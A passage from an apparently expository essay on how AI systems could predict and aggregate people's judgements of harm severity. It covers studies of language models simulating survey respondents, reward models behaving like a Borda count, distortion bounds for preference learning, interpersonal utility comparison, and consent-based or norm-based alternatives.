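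WildGuard, a model built to flag unsafe requests, did worse than random numbers because its yes-or-no verdicts count as 0 or 100 and many of the requests are borderline. Giving GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings reduced its error by about a quarter. Giving it a summary it had written from those ratings helped only about half as much, so the summary must have left out much of what the ratings contained.

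An average error of nearly 20 points is still large. If the model predicts 60 for a request about reading someone's messages, the person's rating could easily be 40 or 80. Part of the error probably comes from the raters, since some of them gave very different ratings to two wordings of the same request. No model could predict such answers precisely. It's unclear how much of the remaining error a better model could remove, though GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1.

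Personalisation also takes a lot of answers. With only 10 or 20 examples, Li and colleagues got better predictions by choosing the examples most similar to the new request, but this advantage was gone by 50. Choosing similar examples spares people fewer questions than it seems to, because each new request needs different examples.

The test requests were new to the model but not very unusual, because they came from the same collection as the examples. That collection could include two versions of the same original request, so some test requests may have closely resembled an example. The results therefore show that a model can partly predict how Ines would rate another request of a familiar kind. They are much weaker evidence about kinds of harm that her ratings didn't cover.

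### Groups and individuals

A model could predict the average rating well while being wrong about most individuals. Li and colleagues measured every error against individual ratings, so their results don't show how well the models predict averages.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested both. They gave four language models facts about a real person, such as her age, sex and education, and asked how she had answered a survey question. The questions came from an American survey of social attitudes and from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They compared the models' answers with those from a lookup table that gives the most common answer among other people with similar characteristics.

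| Survey | Lookup table, correct answers | Language models, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| American attitudes | 59% | 50–59% |
| Values in 63 countries | about 39% | 17–28% |

No model beat the table, but the models were much better at predicting the overall spread of answers. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer, the combined predictions for the American survey came very close to the real distribution. The predictions for the world survey were fairly close for the three models that mostly gave usable output.

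The models' main mistake was to treat people as typical members of their groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence real Americans had in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. More capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. Raters' traits also explained little of the variation in PluriHarms. A system would therefore learn little about Ines's dislikes from her age, education and country, and much more from her own earlier answers. If it guessed from her traits, it would probably be too confident.

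These surveys didn't ask about harm, so the size of the errors may differ for severity ratings. But language models also exaggerate in moral dilemmas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models agreed with people's average preferences but followed them almost every time, while people were more divided. This would badly distort a scale based on choice shares. If 60% of people call one harm worse than another, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 1.5, or 0.4. If a model makes the same choice 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6, over eleven times as large.

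The models' answers also depended on the language of the prompt, and matched people's preferences well in some languages and poorly in others. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), some models reproduced a meaningful part of the differences between countries but not the actual levels. On one of the survey's three outcomes, the country averages from GPT and Grok correlated with the real ones at only 0.185 and 0.193. A developer who used such a model to estimate severities for a country without survey data could get both the levels and the order of countries wrong.

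Training on real questionnaires may help. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) describes a model trained on complete sets of answers to predict a person's later answers from earlier ones. The researchers tested it on new questions, new populations and both at once. It got better at predicting several of a person's answers together, but was only about as accurate as other methods on single questions.

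### Familiar words with new meanings

An AI system may predict people's answers less accurately when the questions are unfamiliar. In a 2023 study, Danica Dillion and co-authors found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. But the scenarios came from published psychology studies, so the model may have seen very similar text in training.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. The table shows four of them, with average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A negative rating means the act is wrong, and a positive rating means it is good.

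| What the person does | Change of wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off debts before buying ... | "things for themselves" to "food for their children" | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to ... | "shame him" to "shave him" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closes the lift on an elderly ... | "neighbor" to "mosquito" | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
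| Copies a classmate's ... | exam answers to notes about the exam | −2.24 to −1.27 | −3.80 to −2.37 |

In the first three cases, people's judgments changed but the model's output hardly did. The mosquito example is unrealistic, and a model might reasonably treat it as a typing error, but letting one's children go hungry to pay a debt is a realistic case. The model did distinguish copying answers from copying notes, so it wasn't just matching words. A larger model might do better on all four cases, but Schröder and colleagues found notable discrepancies even in CENTAUR, a model that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

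Some of the models' accuracy may come from similarities between questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with simple programs that predict answers from how similar the questions are in meaning. The language models usually predicted better, but on one dataset the simple programs did as well when only about 20% of the human answers were available. A system that relies on similarity will be least accurate about harms unlike any that people have rated, which is where predictions are most needed.

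### Knowing when a prediction is unreliable

A wrong prediction may do less damage if the system has low confidence in it, because the system can then ask. Few of these results help show whether models are less confident when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues come closest, since they scored the probabilities that models gave to each answer. On both surveys, the models gave somewhat less probability than the lookup table did to the answers people chose. But a single score for all the answers can't show whether a model was less confident about the ones it got wrong.

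Researchers could test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy by asking it to predict 50 of Ines's ratings and estimate the error in each prediction. If its errors averaged 10 points when it was confident and 35 when it wasn't, an assistant could rely on the confident predictions and ask Ines about the others. The test wouldn't cover kinds of harm missing from those 50 ratings, and a model can be confident but wrong about a new harm that it mistakes for a familiar one.

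Comparing several models' answers to new scenarios could reveal some errors. Schröder and colleagues found that different models gave very different answers to such scenarios, and when models disagree, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

### Harms without precedent

For some new harms, Ines may not have an attitude to predict. Suppose she is on a long flight on her mother's birthday, and her assistant can either text her mother or call her using a synthetic imitation of Ines's voice. Ines has never heard her voice imitated this way. She might be charmed by the call, or horrified that a machine had fooled her mother.

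The assistant could start from what it knows she cares about, as de Font-Reaulx suggests. An imitation could make her mother easier to defraud, or make friends doubt that a call is from Ines. But the formula requires the probabilities of these consequences, which Ines may not have considered and which are hard to estimate for a new technology. It also requires an estimate of how much she would mind the imitation itself. The assistant can therefore justify only a wide range of severities.

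Suppose that, on a scale of Ines's own preferences, the call is worth 20 more to her than the text message if we ignore any dislike of the imitation. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she would barely mind, with a severity of 2, and a 20% chance that she would be horrified, with a severity of 60. The expected severity is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 60 = 13.6

An assistant that followed its best estimate would make the call, which has an expected gain of 6.4 but would horrify her one time in five.

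If the assistant can reach her, it could ask first and call only if she didn't mind. The expected gain would then be 0.8 × 18 = 14.4, so asking is worthwhile as long as the interruption reduces that gain by less than 8. Asking also gives her the chance to consent. But her answer could depend heavily on the wording, since "surprise your mother" and "fake your voice" describe the same call. Playing her a short sample first would help, because she would be judging something she had heard. An assistant that asked about everything new would wear her out, and she might start agreeing without reading the questions.

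The assistant could instead send the text message and let Ines decide about the call when she lands. This requires no estimate of severity, and the only harm here is a late phone call. Waiting can do much more harm in other cases. If a fraudster were already phoning Ines's mother in Ines's voice and the assistant waited until Ines landed, her mother could lose her savings.

Acting on the worst plausible severity means treating the imitation as a harm of 60 and never making the call without permission. This protects Ines if she would be horrified, but four times out of five it gives up a gain of 18 for no benefit. The rule would also block most uses of new technology, because almost any of them could plausibly upset someone badly. And it gives little guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. For example, the assistant might have to read private messages to find Ines's mother and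 warn her about the fraudster. The decision would then depend on which disasters the developer had thought plausible.

Asking seems best whenever the assistant can reach Ines in time, and deferring is better than guessing if the delay does little damage. When there is no time to ask or defer, assuming the worst makes most sense for harms that can't be undone. The assistant should record the situation along with Ines's answer, because agreeing to let it imitate her voice on a birthday call doesn't mean she has agreed to let it do the same with her bank.

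## How can different people's dislikes be added up?

An assistant's decisions often affect several people. Suppose a delivery robot is about to crash and must break either Ines's wrist or her neighbour's. Even if the robot knew every choice the two of them would ever make, it couldn't tell from those choices whose broken wrist would be worse. That requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that an outcome is worse for one person than another outcome is for someone else.

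The broken wrist is at −100 on the scale built from Ines's gambles, but multiplying all her utilities by ten would fit her choices equally well and put the wrist at −1,000. If the neighbour's wrist is at −300 on his own scale, it looks three times as bad as hers on her first scale and less than a third as bad on her second. We can't use her occasional mistakes to choose between her two scales, because utilities ten times as large with a β a tenth as large would predict exactly the same mistakes.

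The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no scientific test could settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. In 1938 he retold a story about a Brahmin who told an official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could think of no observation that would refute him. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but regarded this as an ethical assumption.

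John Harsanyi, another economist, answered in 1955 that people constantly make these comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. People react differently to the same event because of differences such as those in their bodies and upbringing. If psychologists understood these causes well enough, they could work out how strongly a particular person would react.

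Harsanyi also proved a theorem in favour of adding. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so do society's. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person in it is. Then society's utility W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Doubling all of Ines's utilities and halving her weight leaves W unchanged, so choosing the weights is the same problem as comparing her utilities with other people's. The theorem is also about gambles. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training chatbots with data from people who disagree, justifies adding utilities by appealing to widely accepted axioms, but notes that its own utilities are for guaranteed outcomes, not gambles.

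Robbins was right that choices alone can't show which of two people has the stronger dislike, but there is other evidence. Hardly anyone doubts that losing a hand would be worse for Ines than a grazed knee would be for her neighbour. Harsanyi's method is convincing for large differences like this, but much less so for deciding which of two people would mind the same fracture more.

### Three ways to set the scale

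In practice, anyone who adds up different people's utilities needs a convention for putting them on one scale. One convention gives everyone the same range, with their worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Another gives everyone the same variance, which measures how spread out a person's utilities are. A third converts everyone's utilities into money.

Suppose a city has a list of ten harms and can prevent just one more of them. Ines minds only one of them, being snooped on. Her neighbour minds five, all equally, including noise at night. She would pay €50 to stop the snooping, and he would pay €100 to stop the noise.

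| Convention | Snooping, for Ines | Noise, for her neighbour | The city prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Equal variance | 3.3 | 2.0 | Snooping |
| Money | €50 | €100 | Noise |

To give everyone's severities equal variance, we divide each person's ten severities by their standard deviation. If each harm a person minds counts as 1 and the rest count as 0, the standard deviation is 0.3 for Ines and 0.5 for her neighbour.

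Equal range favours people with little at stake, because somebody whose worst outcome on the list is a minor annoyance gets as much weight as somebody whose worst outcome is a disaster. Equal variance has a similar fault, and also favours people who care about only a few things. Measuring dislikes in money favours people who have more of it. Under the first two conventions, a harm's score also depends on what else is on the list. If the city added a harm that the neighbour minded twice as much as noise, his score for noise would drop from 1 to 0.5 under equal range, though he would mind the noise as much as before.

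Tables of disability weights use a version of equal range, because they set full health at 0 and death at 1 for everyone. A shared scale is easier to defend as a rule of fairness than as a measurement. It would give the Brahmin and the untouchable the same weight without showing that they suffer equally.

### Sixty against forty

Suppose the scale is settled, and 100 people vote on policy A. Sixty mildly prefer having it, by 1 unit each, and forty strongly dislike it, by 10 units each. The policy wins by 60 to 40. But its supporters gain 60 units in total and its opponents lose 400, so adding up the utilities gives the opposite answer.

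A reward model trained on these people's comparisons could give either answer. If everyone always chooses the option they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model puts it ahead by ln(60/40), or 0.4. If people instead choose noisily, with β set to 1, the supporters pick A only 73% of the time and the opponents almost never do. A then wins 44% of comparisons and is behind by 0.25. The true average difference is 3.4 units against A, so the model gets the direction right but greatly understates how bad A is. If the supporters pick A more than five times in six, A is ahead again, so the forty people's strong dislike affects the result only when the other sixty choose inconsistently enough.

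### One reward model for everybody

With more than two options, a single reward model behaves like a voting method called the Borda count, which scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins against alternatives drawn at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), proves that the two produce the same ranking, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give every option any reward. When a Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as it can, the share of comparisons it predicts each option will win equals the share that option really wins. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so options with higher rewards also have higher Borda scores.

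*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red ranks above green for all five people and above blue for two, so it scores 7. Counted the same way, blue scores 6 and green scores 2. A chatbot trained on these comparisons would lean towards red, though most people's favourite is blue.

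Red may be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and the two people who rank blue last may hate it. But the Borda count doesn't measure how strongly they dislike blue, and it picks red only because green is an option. Nobody prefers green to red, yet without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2. This matters for chatbots because developers choose which answers people compare. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding several near-copies of one answer can change the rewards of the others. Giving less weight to similar answers reduces the problem, but somebody has to decide which answers count as similar.

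Developers often simplify the data first by replacing people's split judgements about each pair of answers with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win, so blue would come first. Real reward models also can't set each answer's reward independently, because they calculate rewards from features that answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Luise Ge and co-authors that such a model can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first.

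### How much can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose by learning from comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

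If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. At β = 5, somebody comparing the best possible option with the worst gets it wrong about 0.7% of the time, and the limit is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.5.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a city is choosing among a great many policies. For about 9% of people, one policy has a utility of 1 and all the others have a utility of 0, perhaps because only that policy keeps them from serious harm. Everyone else gives that policy 0 and all the others 0.04. The 9% nearly always choose the policy that protects them, while the rest choose against it only slightly more than half the time, because they hardly care. These effects cancel out, so every comparison between two policies splits evenly, and no method can identify the special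 policy from the comparisons. Its average utility is about 0.092, compared with 0.036 for each of the others, so picking another policy gives an average utility about 2.5 times lower.

Gölz and colleagues compare standard training, which fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, with Nash learning, which has no reward model. Nash learning treats training as a game between two chatbots, where a chatbot wins when people prefer its answer to the other's. The goal is an equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time. In the colour example, the equilibrium is to always answer blue, because blue beats each of the others. If blue beat red, red beat green and green beat blue, the equilibrium would be to give each colour as the answer some of the time.

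| Worst-case distortion at β = 5 | Any answer allowed | Model kept close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Above 2.5, at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last column matters because developers usually stop a chatbot from behaving too differently from the model they started with. If most of the comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives, standard training fits the reward model mainly to those comparisons. The reward model can then rank the remaining answers in the wrong order, even though those are the only ones the chatbot is likely to use.

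Even the best possible guarantee allows a large loss. With only two options, both methods pick whichever wins more comparisons, so Nash learning would also adopt policy A if its sixty supporters answered consistently enough. If we rescale the utilities in that example to run from 0 to 1, rejecting A has an average utility of 0.4, nearly 7 times the 0.06 from adopting it. That factor is within the theorem's limit, which is above 8 here because answers that consistent require a β above 16.

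Using the same β for everyone also builds in a comparison of how strong different people's preferences are. If Ines answers carefully and her neighbour carelessly, the model treats her preferences as stronger than his, even if he minds everything as much as she does.

### A defence of standard training

Nika Haghtalab, an author of the earlier paper, also co-wrote a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. The reply concludes that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. It analyses a version of standard training that clips the learned rewards so that none can be extreme. In a representative case, this version's distortion is roughly proportional to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of how many times more or less common an answer is in the comparisons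 than in the original model's output. With no mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible result apart from a constant factor.

The two papers are consistent. Gölz and colleagues proved the exponential loss for unclipped rewards and data that differed greatly from the original model's answers, and left open what happens without a mismatch. Because B is a logarithm, an answer that is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons contributes only about 7. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore supports standard training unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who reuse comparisons collected for a different model have more reason to worry than those who collect new ones. But both papers judge methods by average utility, which is the right goal only if utilities should be added up at all.

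### Headaches and a death

If severities add up, enough mild headaches are worse than a death. Suppose a death is ten million times as bad as a headache. A system that minimises total severity would then let one person die to spare ten million and one people a headache. Many people find this unacceptable, whatever the ratio. In a similar case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician trapped in a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching.

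The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepted the conclusion about headaches in 1997. He argued that people already make such trades, for example by setting speed limits high enough that some people die, because lower limits would inconvenience everyone else. Individuals also make them when they drive to a pharmacy to treat a headache, since the trip carries a tiny risk of killing someone. If that risk is 1 in 100 million, then 100 million such trips would kill about one person.

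One could object that a small risk to many people differs from the certain death of one. Beckers and colleagues note that people react differently to a policy sure to harm one particular person than to one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, though the expected harm is equal. They also react differently when a policy's 1,000 victims all come from one disadvantaged group than when the victims are random. Plain addition ignores both differences. These reactions seem a good reason to care how harm is distributed, but they don't show that headaches can never outweigh a death, because with enough trips somebody's death is nearly certain too.

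A threshold would block the conclusion by ruling that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. The conscience calculator's two levels of wrongs work like this. Applied strictly, though, the rule would also forbid any risk of death for the sake of relieving headaches. An assistant could never send anyone to the pharmacy for painkillers, even if everyone involved preferred to accept the tiny risk. Also, wherever the threshold was set between a headache and death, enough cases of a harm just above it could outweigh a death, while no number of cases of a slightly milder harm could.

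Alex Voorhoeve proposed a less arbitrary version in 2014. A smaller harm counts against a greater one only if a person facing the smaller harm could permissibly save herself from it rather than save a stranger from the greater one. Ines could permissibly save her own leg rather than a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but she couldn't permissibly let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a death. This matches many people's judgements, but a system would have to learn what people may do as well as what they dislike.

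Giving priority to the worst off means giving a harm more weight when it falls on someone who is already badly off or would become so. This raises the number of headaches it takes to outweigh a death without making the number infinite. If the extra weight triples the badness of a death, it takes thirty million headaches to outweigh it instead of ten million. Maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is the extreme version, which ranks options only by how well off the worst-off person is in each. Under maximin, no number of headaches could justify a death, but the rule would also impose large losses on everyone else to make the worst-off person slightly better off.

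### Do people favour sums or compromises?

The Nash product, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, falls between adding and maximin. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether adding or multiplying better fits people's judgements. Participants imagined that a health department was choosing between three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". The table shows one scenario, with each number giving the dollars saved per medical visit.

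| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal is best by the sum, although it gives one group almost nothing, while the third is best by the product. Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times or years of life, and some participants saw charts to help them understand the numbers. When the two rules gave different answers, participants strongly preferred the one from the product. Language models' judgements differed from people's in important ways, so a developer couldn't safely ask a model what people would consider a fair compromise.

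The sum and the product usually gave the same result, though. They favored different proposals in only 0.8% of all the scenarios the researchers could build from the values 1, 51 and 101, and in about 17% of scenarios with random values. The words "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept. Every proposal was a benefit, so the study doesn't show how people would share out harms. Nor does it show that people want to protect the worst off however much that lowers the total. Moore and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants preferred the larger total to maximin.

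The product can also be used when nobody knows how to compare people's scales. If we double all of Ines's utilities, the product doubles for every option, so the ranking stays the same. The product still requires a zero for each person, usually what they would get if the group reached no agreement. It fails if an option leaves somebody below that zero, which makes it awkward for choosing between harms.

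A system that multiplied people's utilities instead of adding them would also need richer data. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the even answer. If each person compares only one pair of answers, the data can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposite preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them.

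### Letting people refuse

A system could check which options people would put up with, instead of adding up their dislikes. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to turn individual consent into collective consent. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones they accept. The result is a list of permitted options, which may be empty, and somebody chooses from it later.

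They give three reasons for keeping an option off the list: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. The first reason requires only a threshold. If the sixty supporters are the only people who accept policy A, it passes at a threshold of 50% and fails at two thirds.

For the second reason, they give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group S out of n people can block an option if

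1. nobody in S accepts it, and
2. everyone in S prefers more than a fraction 1 − |S|/n of all the options to it.

To block A, its forty opponents need to prefer more than 60% of the options to it. With ten policies, they can block A if all forty rank at least seven of them above it. If the only options are A and no A, they prefer just half of the options to A, so they can't block it. Adding a third policy that they also prefer to A would give them the veto. Like the Borda count, this veto depends on which options are on the list.

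The method doesn't need to compare how strongly different people dislike something, because it uses only each person's ranking and which options they accept. For the same reason, it can't protect people according to how much they would suffer. Suppose an option would kill one person to spare a million others a headache. She makes up about a millionth of the population. Even if she ranks that option last out of ten, she prefers only 90% of the options to it, far less than the share she needs to block it. Giving every individual a full veto would save her, but it would also let anyone block any option. Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people accept it. They tested their methods on five datasets about elections, the ethics of AI and moral decisions. Methods that could violate one of the three principles in theory also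 violated it on real data.

### Agreed norms instead of sums

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that the preferences people report are the wrong thing to aggregate. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, but the preferences leave much of these out, so a total of reported preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. Adding up reports also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the city adds up the severities people report, Ines's neighbour can get quieter nights by claiming that noise is agony. People sometimes report whether something meets a particular standard, such as being harmless, and a developer may mistake this for an overall preference.

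Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the standards of a good assistant. On this view, an assistant looking for Ines's stolen bicycle should stay out of the neighbours' messages because the neighbours would never agree to an assistant that read them. It wouldn't need to calculate whether the theft was worse than the snooping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument.

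People want different things from AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when the PRISM survey asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of them, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. Some of that 49% meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. Some participants wanted guardrails and others wanted none. The answers were short, so people may have left out values they care about, and two researchers coding the same answers agreed only moderately. Still, it would be hard for one reward model to serve all these people.

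The same disagreement is a problem for negotiated norms, since people who can't agree on what truthfulness means may not agree on a standard for assistants either. A defender of aggregation can also ask how negotiators could reach a fair agreement without knowing how much each side minds. If they ignore strength, sixty people with a mild preference can outvote forty who would suffer badly, but taking strength into account still requires interpersonal comparisons. Negotiation may also favour people with more power, whereas a sum can give everyone's dislikes equal weight. The defender can treat the complaint that reported preferences are uninformed or insincere as a reason to collect better information before adding it up.

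Norms are most useful in ordinary cases, where they spare a system calculations it would probably get wrong. "Don't read other people's messages without permission" settles what to do about the bicycle, and people can check whether an assistant obeys it. But the neighbours might want an exception for emergencies, such as when a fraudster is about to take Ines's mother's savings. To decide how serious an emergency has to be, they would need to compare how much some people mind being snooped on with how much others mind being robbed.
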